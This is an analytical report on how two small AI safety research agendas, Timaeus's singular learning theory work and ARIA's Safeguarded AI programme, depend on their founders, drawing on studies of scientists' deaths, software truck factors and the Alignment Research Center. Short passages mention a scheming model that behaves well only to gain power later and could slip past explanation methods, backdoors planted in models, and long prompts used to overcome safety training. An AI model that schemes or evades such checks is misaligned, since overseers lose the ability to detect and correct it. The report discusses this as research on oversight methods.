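# Building organizations around one researcher's agenda: Timaeus and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

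## The two agendas, the people who began them, and the question

AI safety is research on keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Alignment research is the part concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Researchers tend to organise their work into agendas, which are connected sets of research problems, methods and claims about why solving those problems would make AI safer. Large AI companies run some agendas. Others begin with one or two people and an online post, and may end when those people lose interest, take another job or decide the idea was wrong.

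Two of these small agendas gained institutions of their own, starting in 2023. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that a few researchers wanted to apply to alignment, got a nonprofit named Timaeus. The Open Agency Architecture, a plan by David Dalrymple, known as davidad, became Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the British public body ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency). In 2025 and 2026, Timaeus merged into a larger nonprofit, while davidad cancelled part of the programme and later passed the rest to a successor. For anyone who funds or joins such work, this history bears on the practical question of whether an institution makes an agenda less dependent on the person who started it, or only makes it dependent on someone or something else.

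### What each agenda proposes

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different settings of the parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) produce the same behaviour. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory over several decades by connecting statistics with algebraic geometry (Lin, 2023, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*). Researchers later applied it to safety under the name developmental interpretability, which uses tools from SLT to study how structure forms inside a network during training. One of these tools is the local learning coefficient (LLC), a number that measures how complex a trained model is near its current parameters.

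The approach rests on the hope that networks acquire important structure in abrupt changes, called phase transitions, and that people who can detect these changes can stop dangerous capabilities or values from developing. In *Announcing Timaeus*, Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) set out this hope and the best objection they knew, which was that although phase transitions do occur in training, nobody had yet established how common they are or whether they make a good target for alignment. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. This removed a doubt about whether the methods could run on large models, but left open how much of what matters in a network forms in phase transitions.

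The Open Agency Architecture (OAA), by contrast, aims to let people use a powerful AI system without having to understand or trust its inner workings. People would first build a formal model of the relevant part of the world and specify explicitly what counts as safe. The AI would then have to supply a proof that any plan it proposed meets the specification. The general technique, formal verification, uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system meets a stated specification. In Safeguarded AI, the part that lets an output through only if it comes with a checked guarantee is called the gatekeeper. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Davidad called the first version an early draft and said only that it was "probably worth the reader's time". The programme has since narrowed. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it now builds open-source tools that let large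 numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software, hardware and control systems, and it tests these tools first in cybersecurity.

### The people

Watanabe is the originator of SLT, meaning the person who first set out its ideas, but he did not found Timaeus. When van Wingerden and colleagues announced the organisation, they credited him with founding the subject, but their lists of staff, collaborators and advisers do not include him.

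Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who had worked on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic, brought the theory into alignment and championed it. He was Research Director of Timaeus from the start and left academia in early 2025 to direct its research, according to *Daniel Murfet* by MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. Jesse Hoogland, the Executive Director, came from theoretical physics and had co-founded a health-technology company before turning to AI safety. In *Embryology of AI*, Labenz introduced Murfet and Hoogland as the founders of Timaeus. The launch announcement lists a core team of four, with Stan van Wingerden responsible for operations and finances and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel for strategy and outreach.

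Davidad's position was different, because he both wrote the plan and ran the programme, deciding how to spend public money on it. According to ARIA's *Introducing our Programme Directors* (2023), he had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, worked as a senior software engineer at Twitter and held a research fellowship in technical AI safety at Oxford before the agency hired him. In March 2024 he added a note to his original post saying that "my ARIA programme thesis" had largely overtaken it. The Alignment Forum's *Open Agency Architecture* also credits Eric Drexler, a researcher who had proposed a related design earlier in 2022.

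Nora Ammann is davidad's successor. She co-founded PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation now called Principles of Intelligence, and led it from 2021 until she joined Safeguarded AI as Technical Specialist, the programme's second role.

Losing Murfet would threaten only the effort to turn Watanabe's theorems into safety research. The theorems themselves would stand whatever happened to Timaeus, and statisticians could go on using them. With Safeguarded AI, the plan, the programme thesis and the choice of what to fund all came from one person, so a change in his views could affect all three at once.

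### A nonprofit and a government programme

A research nonprofit is a private organisation that pays researchers from grants and donations and has no owners who profit from it. It chooses its own research problems, as long as it can find funders who agree with the choice. Timaeus began with a $142,000 grant, which another organisation, Ashgro, received and administered on its behalf as its fiscal sponsor.

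ARIA is a public agency for high-risk research, which the British government modelled on the American defence research agency DARPA, as UKTN's *ARIA* (2023) reported. Each programme has a Programme Director, who designs it, selects the outside teams to fund (ARIA calls them Creators), sets their technical goals and can redirect or stop their work. Directors usually serve three years and may stay for two more, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026).

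A nonprofit's founders keep their posts but have to persuade funders repeatedly. An ARIA director has a large approved budget and wide freedom to spend it, but knows from the start that the job is temporary.

### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- December 2022: Davidad posted the Open Agency Architecture online.
- January 2023: The British government legally established ARIA.
- June 2023: The founders of Timaeus began to plan it. On 19 June a two-week summit on SLT and alignment opened in Berkeley.
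- 11 September 2023: ARIA named davidad as one of its first eight Programme Directors, out of nearly 400 applicants.
- 22 October 2023: Timaeus announced its launch.
- 1 February 2024: Davidad's thesis for Safeguarded AI came out.
- 2024: Ammann left PIBBSS for ARIA.
- Early 2025: Murfet left the University of Melbourne to direct research at Timaeus.
- 28 November 2025: In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview, davidad explained why he had cancelled the programme's machine learning part, the original Technical Area 2 (TA2).
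- By 30 April 2026: Davidad had handed the programme to Ammann and moved to the role of Technical Advisor.
- May 2026: ARIA published a second thesis. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* puts more money into tools and no longer counts on early international agreement to use a gatekeeper.
- June 2026: Researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute launched a joint nonprofit, Sequent. Two weeks later its head, Geoffrey Irving, renamed it Resolution. Irving, in *We're changing our name*, explained that a formal verification start-up already used the first name.
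- By September 2026: A group working on agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems, had joined Resolution, as its members announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*.
- Late 2026: ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects under Safeguarded AI with £22m.

The two histories are connected in several ways. Van Wingerden and colleagues named two advisers to Timaeus at its founding, one of them davidad, whom ARIA had appointed six weeks before. When Ammann left PIBBSS, she joined its board together with Gietelink Oldenziel of Timaeus. In July 2025 ARIA signed a collaboration agreement with the government institute whose alignment team later merged with Timaeus. The cases therefore come from one small network of people who shared a taste for mathematical approaches to safety, though this doesn't mean that one organisation steered the other. If both turn out the same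 way, that is weaker evidence of a general pattern than two unconnected cases would be.

### Key-person dependence

Key-person dependence is how much an agenda would stall or change if one person left or changed their mind. It has four parts, and an agenda can depend heavily on someone for one part and hardly at all for another.

- Direction is about who chooses the problems. Davidad and three colleagues ended the original TA2 in the course of two conversations, by his own account in the November 2025 interview.
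- Production is about who can do the work. In ARIA's *Funded projects* the theory teams alone sit at universities from Edinburgh and Oxford to Pisa and Tallinn, so the mathematics does not wait on any one researcher.
- Resources are about who brings in money and staff. Nora Ammann, in *New Executive Team and Board*, wrote that she had not considered leaving PIBBSS until davidad encouraged her to apply to ARIA.
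- Credibility is about whose name makes others take the agenda seriously. The founders of Resolution expected to attract leading theorists partly because of the scientific reputations of Irving and Murfet, and they mentioned twice that Murfet had given up tenure.

An institution can work on these parts separately. ARIA appointed Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, as Scientific Director of Safeguarded AI, and its *Corporate Plan 2025* (2025) presents the appointment as a sign of the talent the agency attracts. A second famous researcher makes a programme's credibility less dependent on the first, but has no effect on its direction if the same Programme Director still decides what to fund.

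ARIA's position is that its programmes should outlive their founders, and that a change of director can bring new ideas where other organisations would see only disruption. Its experience is more mixed. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) newly lists "Key personnel changes and business continuity" among the top three operational risks. That entry covers the whole agency, in a year when its chief executive and finance chief both left, so it cannot be attributed to Safeguarded AI specifically. The remedies are written process maps, role descriptions and contracts for temporary staff. These preserve knowledge of how to run a programme, but would do little to replace a director's judgement about which research to back. The same report records that work on another programme, about tools for collective decision-making, had stopped while its director, Nicole Wheeler, was on extended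 leave. Her absence stalled the programme, though she was still designing it, which is the stage at which it would depend on her most.

Dependence on an originator or champion can fall in two ways that outsiders can easily confuse. It is reduced if, for a given part, several people or bodies could each keep the agenda going without that person, and none of them has become irreplaceable in turn. For direction, this would mean that other researchers already choose problems and that their choices stand when the founder disagrees. For resources, it would mean that the work has several funders and could continue if any one of them withdrew.

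The dependence is relocated if the agenda no longer needs its founder but another single person, funder or body has gained the same control over it. This happens when a successor inherits all of the original director's powers, even if the handover is smooth, or when the head of a parent organisation could close a research line that its founder used to protect. Relocation may still be an improvement. A large organisation may be less likely to disappear than one person is to change careers, and a new director may have better judgement than the old one. But one decision could still stall or change the agenda, and people who join it expecting otherwise would be mistaken about their risk.

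The institution's survival is a poor measure of either outcome, because a programme can keep its name, budget and staff while dropping the claims that led people to support it. By the definition above, that is a change in the agenda. Neither case has provided a clean test, because neither man has fully left. Davidad still advises Safeguarded AI, and Murfet is on the founding team of Resolution. Fields where the central person left for good provide better evidence of how a departure affects research.

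## What happens to research elsewhere when its central person leaves

Economists have measured the effect of losing a central person most carefully in the life sciences, where large databases record who published with whom. Programmers count how many people a software project can lose and still continue. AI safety has at least one comparable case, the Alignment Research Center, whose founder left for a government job in 2024 and came back two years later.

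### When leading life scientists die

Comparing fields that lost a leader with fields that kept theirs can mislead, because people often leave research that is already failing. Sudden deaths avoid most of this problem because their timing is unrelated to how the research was going. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010) covers 112 elite American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. They came from a pool of 10,349, about 5% of the profession, chosen for unusually large grants, many citations or patents, major prizes, or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. On average, the 112 died at 57 and left 139 papers and 47 coauthors.

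The study followed 5,267 of the coauthors, all faculty at American medical schools. The economists matched 96% of them with scientists at a similar career stage and with similar past output who had worked in a similar way with a star who was still alive. They estimated the effect of a star's death by taking the change in the bereaved coauthors' output after the death and subtracting the change in their matches' output over the same years. Papers counted for more if they appeared in journals whose articles other researchers cite often.

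The coauthors' output fell by 8.2% and did not recover. Some of this loss was joint papers that the star's death prevented, but the coauthors' output of papers written without the star also fell, by about 5%. The decline took three to four years to become statistically clear. The economists suggest that coauthors were still working on the last ideas they had from the star, and that many did not feel the absence until they next applied for a grant. As a check, the economists assigned invented death dates to the matched scientists and found no effect.

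Coauthors' output fell most when their own research topics overlapped most with the star's. Coauthors of stars with links to grant panels did not lose more than others, as they should have if stars had mainly supplied money and contacts. Working at the same institution as the star made no measurable difference either. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the star had been a source of ideas that nobody else could supply, but they called the evidence circumstantial because they could not rule out other kinds of patronage, such as influence over journal editors. If that conclusion is right, replacing a founder with a good administrator and a secure budget would make up for only a small part of the loss.

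A study of coauthors alone cannot show what happens to the field, because other people may take up the work. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, therefore counted papers by everyone in the field. They studied the deaths of 452 star scientists, this time including deaths after a long illness. They defined a subfield around each paper that the scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. Each subfield consisted of all the articles that a US National Library of Medicine search algorithm identified as similar in content to that paper. This produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They compared these with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around papers by living stars, matched on journal, year, number of authors, citations and the scientist's age.

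After a star researcher died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the subfield's papers before the death, so the increase among everyone else outweighed their decline. Total output rose by about 5%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

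Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and rivals already in the subfield contributed little. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main topics but tended to cite literature from outside it, and much of the growth was in papers that did not cite the star at all. Their work was also unusually influential. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1% of the literature, but no more in the least-cited quarter.

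The stars had apparently not blocked anyone deliberately. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on a grant review panel, and three had been journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, because the growth was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist. Among those subfields, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 22% where research topics were spread widely and by about 7% where they were close together. The difference is not statistically significant, but two other measures of how closed a subfield was, including how often its members published with each other, showed the same pattern.

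According to these results, the field kept its output and may have improved, but the star's own agenda shrank because the people who had worked on it published less and their replacements brought other ideas. A funder who wants progress on a disease could accept that outcome, but a funder backing a particular theory of how to make AI safe would have lost much of what it was paying for.

### The truck factor

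In 1994, a user of the programming language Python attended a meeting where the main objection to adopting it was its dependence on its creator, Guido van Rossum. The user then asked the Python mailing list what would happen if van Rossum suddenly died. Programmers later called this risk the truck factor, or bus factor, defined as the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave a project in serious trouble.

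Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, turned the idea into a five-step algorithm that needs only a project's record of changes. They define serious trouble as the point when fewer than half of the files still have an author who knows them well.

1. List the source files in the latest version, leaving out documentation and code copied from other projects.
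2. Merge the accounts that belong to one person, such as those that share an email address or have names differing by a single character.
3. Trace the history of each file to find who created it and who changed it, following the file if someone renamed it.
4. Work out who counts as an author of each file, using the score below.
5. Remove the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeat until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

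The score in step 4 is the degree of authorship (DOA):

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number that everyone else made. Creating a file adds about as much to a developer's score as seven later changes, and other people's changes slowly reduce it. To count as an author, a developer needs a score of at least 3.293 that is also more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

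An invented project has ten files and three developers. Ana created file 6 and changed it 5 times, Ben changed it 12 times and Chloe changed it once. Ana's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.820 − 0.321 × ln(14), or about 4.36. Ben's is 3.293 + 1.968 − 0.321 × ln(7), or about 4.64, and Chloe's is about 2.53. Ana reaches 94% of Ben's score, so both count as authors of the file, but Chloe doesn't because she fails both tests.

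Suppose the same calculation for the other files makes Ana an author of files 1 to 6, Ben of files 6 to 9, and Chloe of files 5 and 10. The algorithm removes Ana first because she has the most files.

| Developers removed | Files that still have an author | Share of files | Truck factor so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Ana | 5 to 10 | 60% | 1 |
| Ana and Ben | 5 and 10 | 20% | 2 |

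After the second removal the share is below half, so the algorithm stops and the truck factor is 2. Chloe is not one of the two people counted, but she might be the person who decides which changes the project accepts, which the calculation would not detect.

When Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular GitHub projects, 65% had a truck factor of 1 or 2. They then surveyed developers from 67 of the projects. In 84% of valid answers, developers agreed at least partly that the method had identified the main authors, but only 53% accepted the truck factor itself. The result also depends heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Apple computers, had a truck factor of 250 when the count included thousands of short installation recipes contributed by users, and 2 without them. A research agenda could similarly look less dependent on a few people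 than it is if the count includes many peripheral contributors.

A low truck factor shows only that a project is vulnerable to losing a few developers. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues traced the histories of 1,932 popular projects to find out what happens when those developers leave. In 315 projects (16%), every developer in the truck factor had left. Of these, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that someone new took on enough of the work to join the core group. This usually happened within a year and became less likely with time.

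In 86% of the surviving projects, the rescue came from a single new developer. For production, these projects had mostly shifted their dependence from one person or small group to another person, but they still count as successes when only survival is measured.

*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on a larger set of 36,464 projects, including many much less popular ones, and found much worse odds of recovery. About 90% had lost their whole core team at least once, and only 27% of those attracted a new core developer. In 96% of the recoveries, one person was responsible. Of the projects that lost their core team, 70% first did so within three years of starting.

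The two studies differ partly because popular projects find successors more easily, and partly because of how they define a departure. In the 2019 study, a developer had left only if someone else changed the project at least a year after that developer's last contribution. A project therefore did not count as a loss if all work on it ended when its last core developer stopped contributing, which makes the 41% too favourable. Both studies also treat a year without contributions as a departure, although some developers come back after longer breaks. Avelino and colleagues tested the one-year limit and found that it would have wrongly counted 18% of core developers as having left at some point.

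They also received answers from 33 of the developers who had rescued a project. Just over half of those who gave a reason had stepped in because they were using the software themselves. The help they mentioned most often was a friendly and active owner or team, and the main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the main copy of the code. Two respondents thought the truck factor hardly mattered for their projects because a company backed them. But the Point Cloud Library, a large project supported by a nonprofit, had a truck factor of 6 and still lost all six people by June 2015. Updates to the nonprofit's own website had stopped the year before.

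AI has since made authorship records harder to interpret, because a developer can now submit code without understanding it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how AI-generated code affects estimates of who knows a project, and therefore of its truck factor. Counts of research papers or proofs written with AI help would have the same problem.

### The Alignment Research Center without its founder

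The Alignment Research Center (ARC) resembles Timaeus more closely than a medical laboratory or a software project does, because it is a small nonprofit with a theoretical agenda that began with one person. Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded it in 2021 and was at first its only researcher. He first worked on getting an AI model to report its knowledge truthfully, even when a false answer would look better to the people judging it. ARC later concentrated on mathematical accounts of why a neural network behaves as it does, which it calls heuristic explanations. Researchers could in principle use these to predict how the network will behave on untested inputs.

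In April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models as part of NIST, the American standards agency. His job was to design and run tests for capabilities that bear on national security (NIST, 2024). Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, took over as ARC's leader.

The theoretical work continued, and later in 2024 the Alignment Research Center published an overview of the research vision behind its recent papers and a paper on backdoors, hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a model. Hilton and others also worked on estimating the probability of outputs so rare that ordinary testing would miss them. Hilton explained in *Low probability estimation* that methods using a model's internal workings did better than simple random sampling.

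In 2025 the remaining researchers changed the agenda's immediate goal to beating random sampling in general. Eric Neyman, in *Competing with sampling*, described this goal as more concrete than the earlier ones and closer to useful applications. If a model does something dangerous on one input in ten million, a developer who tries a million random inputs will probably see nothing wrong, but a calculation from the model's parameters might reveal the danger without anyone having to observe it first. The researchers conjecture that such a calculation can always do at least as well as sampling, which they call the matching sampling principle. Neyman, who first came to ARC as an intern in 2022, judged that theoretical progress was faster in 2025 than at any time since he arrived.

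By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had fairly general methods for one family of these estimation problems. It had also opened a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve its algorithms on simple networks with random parameters. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the physicist Mike Winer wrote that much of what the group now considered central was missing from its earlier public accounts. The results so far concern much simpler systems than the large trained models that worry safety researchers, and the favourable assessment of ARC's pace of progress comes from its own staff.

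David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC, was less convinced. He wrote a series of posts about obstacles to ARC's plan, which ARC recommended to readers. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* he considered a model that is scheming, meaning that it behaves well only to gain power later. The scheming does not improve the model's measured performance, so a method that explains only what improves performance could miss it. A method that explained everything would waste effort on countless irrelevant details, and Matolcsi did not see how ARC could avoid both problems. A commenter who had recently returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most of his questions in 2026 than a year before, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

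Christiano returned as executive director in mid-2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano endorsed the conjecture about sampling and described it as part of a larger plan to explain trained networks, predict how they will behave in new situations and use the predictions to train them better. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He thought that if the approach was going to fail, ARC had a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

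For two years, other people produced ARC's research and changed its direction, and its founder, Christiano, accepted the change when he came back. This is better evidence that ARC had become less dependent on him than survival alone would be. The separation was never complete, though, because an ARC post from before his formal return lists him among the people who did the work. ARC also remained tiny, with five full-time researchers, including Christiano, listed on its team page in September 2026.

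His return also concentrated much of the control in one person again. Christiano is now executive director, president and one of three board members, and he advertised for a chief of staff to manage everything except the research direction. ARC had paused hiring researchers in January 2024, before he left, but he now expected it to grow rapidly and planned a new hiring round. The timing suggests that he still matters for attracting money and staff, although funders may have had other reasons to become more generous by 2026. His attention is also divided, because he still advises the government one day a week and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where he sits on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI.

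### What carries over to a research agenda

Christiano and davidad both chose to step back and remained available afterwards, unlike a scientist who dies suddenly. In the 2019 study, however, advance notice alone apparently did not keep a field on the course its leader had set. About half of the 452 scientists studied died after a long illness, so they had time for what Azoulay and colleagues call "intellectual estate planning", such as choosing close collaborators to lead the field next. Outsiders still moved into their fields, much as they did after sudden deaths.

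A founder's availability after the handover may matter more than advance notice of it. If coauthors suffer mainly from the loss of ideas, a founder who keeps advising can prevent some of the damage. But the founder's presence might also keep outsiders away, since newcomers entered most readily where a dominant figure was gone. Nobody has tested either effect on founders who stay on as advisers.

The size of these effects probably does not transfer to singular learning theory or ARC's agenda. The life scientists had dozens of coauthors and worked in a profession with more than 200,000 medical school faculty, so many outsiders could fill a gap. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where very small teams are normal, such as pure mathematics, and both agendas are close to that description. Both are also young, and software projects most often lost their core developers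 in their first few years.

The truck factor applies less well here, because it counts only the people who produce the work. Safeguarded AI could score high, since people at many universities write its proofs and code. A Programme Director who wrote none of it would not be counted, even though he could end a whole line of funded work, as davidad did with the original TA2. In open-source software, the owner's control is partly limited because anyone who disagrees can copy the code and continue separately. Researchers can do the same with published mathematics, but they would have to find their own funding.

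In the survey of rescuers, most people who saved an abandoned project already depended on it for something else. This suggests a more useful test for a research agenda: whether scientists outside the founding group need its methods for their own work. Those scientists would have a reason to maintain the methods if the founder left.

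## Timaeus from its founding to 2025: people and money

When Murfet took up singular learning theory, it had very few researchers, most of them in Japan. In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024), he described them as Watanabe, Watanabe's students and a few collaborators. Murfet had been following machine learning as a spectator. The success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and an early paper on how neural networks improve predictably with scale persuaded him that the field might have real scientific depth. He opened Watanabe's textbook, decided that geometry could not possibly be useful for statistics, and put the book away, but he came back to it later.

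Murfet was working through the theory in Melbourne with a few students when Gietelink Oldenziel found him and asked how it might apply to alignment. Murfet first answered that it wasn't useful. The alignment research he could follow most easily as a mathematician seemed only distantly related to statistical learning. He changed his mind after reading more about the problem, partly because he already expected AI to keep improving as developers made models larger. By mid-2023 he had outlined the first ideas behind developmental interpretability, drawing on an analogy with developmental biology. Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students then developed them into an agenda.

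The central idea was therefore Murfet's, but he would probably not have applied it to alignment, or not so soon, if a doctoral student hadn't sought him out.

### The summit and the first grant

About 40 people attended the summer 2023 summit in Berkeley in person and 140 attended online, according to the founders' funding application on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. The summit produced more than 30 hours of recorded lectures and ended with the new research agenda. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, took a week off to listen to the lectures.

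The founders applied for money to spend six months finding out whether the agenda was viable. The team would look for phase transitions in several kinds of model and check whether they coincided with the formation of known internal structures. The founders had no other funding. They credited Murfet with first proposing developmental interpretability, and Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel with bringing SLT to the attention of alignment researchers through a series of online posts. They also told funders, "This agenda and its impact would not exist without us." This was a selling point, but it also describes an agenda that depends on key people.

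Manifund's regranting programme gives selected experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 and lets them choose what to fund. In August 2023 four of these experts gave the project a total of $143,200. The main funder was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had supervised Hoogland in the MATS mentoring programme. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review that Manifund published in 2025, Richardson called this the ideal case for regranting, because Hubinger could act on information that other donors lacked.

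Almost nobody had applied SLT to alignment, so the project had no record of results, and few funders could check the mathematics themselves. Hubinger had little to go on beyond having seen how Hoogland worked. The first money came through Hoogland's connections, although the scientific idea was Murfet's. Hubinger had trained Timaeus's Executive Director and led its first grant, and he later became one of its two advisers. Few outsiders were close enough to Timaeus to notice if he had misjudged the project.

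The grant was public, and Hoogland later said that this helped Timaeus gain credibility with other funders and probably played a significant part in later grants. Richardson thought that the later money would probably have come anyway, and that the first grant let Timaeus start several months sooner. His estimate is more believable because he worked for Manifund, which was raising money for its next round of regranting, so he had a reason to claim a larger effect.

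### Four founders and a university group

Timaeus launched in October 2023 with four founders. Murfet led the research, Hoogland ran the organisation, van Wingerden handled the money and Gietelink Oldenziel handled outreach. Murfet was the only established academic, with dozens of published articles. Van Wingerden had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, and Gietelink Oldenziel was still studying for his doctorate at University College London.

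Because the work was divided this way, Timaeus would still have had someone to pay the staff and talk to funders if Murfet had left, and it could have continued the mathematics without Hoogland. But each founder covered his own area almost alone, and only Murfet had the background to choose problems in the underlying theory.

Murfet also kept his post at the University of Melbourne, where his research group worked alongside the nonprofit. Van Wingerden and colleagues named 13 active collaborators at the launch, six of them at Melbourne. A seventh, Liam Carroll, had written his master's thesis under Murfet. Timaeus had just hired its first research assistants, starting with Sai Niranjan and George Wang.

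By early 2024 Timaeus had six people: three core members, two research assistants and a research lead. It described Murfet's group as a close collaborator. The core team had numbered four at the launch, so Timaeus was apparently no longer counting Murfet as staff. When it next asked for donations, in mid-2024, it again described him as a collaborator, but said that he had originated the agenda and was senior author on many of the papers in progress.

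The arrangement was good value for a small nonprofit because Melbourne employed the most experienced researcher and supplied doctoral students, so Timaeus could spend its grants on other people. The drawback was that Timaeus had to share this researcher, its main source of direction, with the university. Much of the early research came from a group that already existed, and the first two papers Timaeus reported were mostly or entirely finished before its launch.

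### Staff and budget

Timaeus was short of money for its first year. In early 2024 it had enough to last until October. It paid well below the usual rates in AI safety research, and warned that it would eventually lose excellent researchers as a result.

By the middle of the year, Timaeus had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff and funding until 1 January 2025. It asked for $670,000 to spend over eight months in a second request on Manifund, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. The budget comes to roughly $157,000 a year for each full-time researcher or assistant and $121,000 for each member of the core and support team. The founders apparently did not plan to pay themselves more than the people they hired.

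Donors gave $80,680, or 12% of the request. Timaeus had proposed four projects on practical safety problems, including one to detect backdoors in models and one to study the use of very long prompts to overcome safety training. It skipped to the last project, a test that would examine how a model reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. Hoogland attributed the change to the missing money and to progress elsewhere that had opened up new possibilities. Donors thus had a large say in which problems Timaeus reached, although Murfet and his colleagues could decide which were worth working on. When Hoogland closed the project in August 2026, he reported that Timaeus had not built the backdoor detector or studied long prompts.

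At the start of 2025, Timaeus reported a team of eight, soon to be as many as 12, and a budget of about $2.5m for the year. It had started with four people and $145,000, which was meant to last six months. On an annual basis, its budget had grown roughly ninefold.

The largest known grants to Timaeus appear in the lists of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises wealthy donors on which grants to make, and in Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025). Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It follows the advice of Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving.

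| Date | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Late 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $455,000 |
| 2024 | Manifund donors | $80,680 |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $343,000 |
| January 2025 | Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice | $1,557,000 in two grants |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $70,000, plus up to $206,000 in matching funds |

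The table leaves out some smaller grants, and the AI Security Institute's grant, because Hoogland named it without giving its size. The institute had also become a research partner. By early 2025 it and Timaeus were working on ways to tell whether a model had memorised a test or could generalise, and on the theoretical limits to compressing a model, which affect how easily a thief could copy one. The institute later paid for a paper on compression.

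### How concentrated the funding became

Timaeus never relied on its first funder for long. In 2023 about three-quarters of the money in the table came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By mid-2024 Timaeus could name four sources for the $800,000 it had raised: Manifund, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Two of them, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, drew on Tallinn's wealth. He had given the latter $692,000 in the same SFF round that first supported Timaeus. Different people made the decisions at each fund, so Timaeus had some protection if one evaluator changed their mind, but less if Tallinn did.

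In 2025 Open Philanthropy became Timaeus's main funder. If Timaeus counted both January grants towards that year's budget, they made up about 62% of it. The share may have grown later. A funding history published by Manifund in 2026 lists 2025 grants of $2m and $1.5m from Coefficient Giving. The $1.5m is probably the January total, rounded down. If so, the $2m was a further grant, and the year's total was about $3.5m.

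SFF recommended $70,000 outright in 2025, a fifth of what it had recommended the year before. It also pledged $206,000 in matching funds, which Timaeus could collect only by raising money elsewhere. Even if Timaeus collected the full match, Coefficient Giving would have provided 85% to 93% of the two funders' total that year, depending on whether the $2m was a separate grant. Including the AI Security Institute's contribution would lower these shares somewhat.

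One possible explanation is that a large funder makes smaller ones less willing to give. A commenter on Manifund's history recalled reading that some SFF evaluators were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to do so. This is second-hand, and SFF may have had other reasons to give less. If the account is right, attracting a large funder can leave an organisation with one main funder, even if nobody intends it.

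Timaeus's funding sources did not become more independent of one another afterwards. In 2026 SFF recommended much more money for Timaeus, but $144,000 of it came from Moskovitz, whose foundation had already paid the January 2025 grants.

By the end of 2025, Timaeus no longer depended on Hoogland's former mentor for money. Its budget was larger than Hubinger and the other regrantors could ever have supplied, but most of it now depended on the judgement of one grantmaking organisation. Timaeus was still better off than in early 2024, when it had only months of funding left and could not pay normal salaries.

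### Murfet gives up tenure

Murfet gave up a tenured professorship at Melbourne to work at Timaeus full time, as Labenz noted when interviewing him and Hoogland. He moved in early 2025, at about the same time as the Open Philanthropy grants. Nobody involved has said publicly that the grants made the move possible, but a year earlier Timaeus could hardly have offered a professor a secure salary.

Murfet's move to Timaeus full time arguably made the agenda safer, mainly because he could give it more attention. Timaeus had been short of people who could set research directions, and he could now do that without a professor's teaching, administration and other research. He was also less likely to leave the project than when he was a collaborator, because tenure is hard to get back. And he had more time to train people who might one day choose problems without him.

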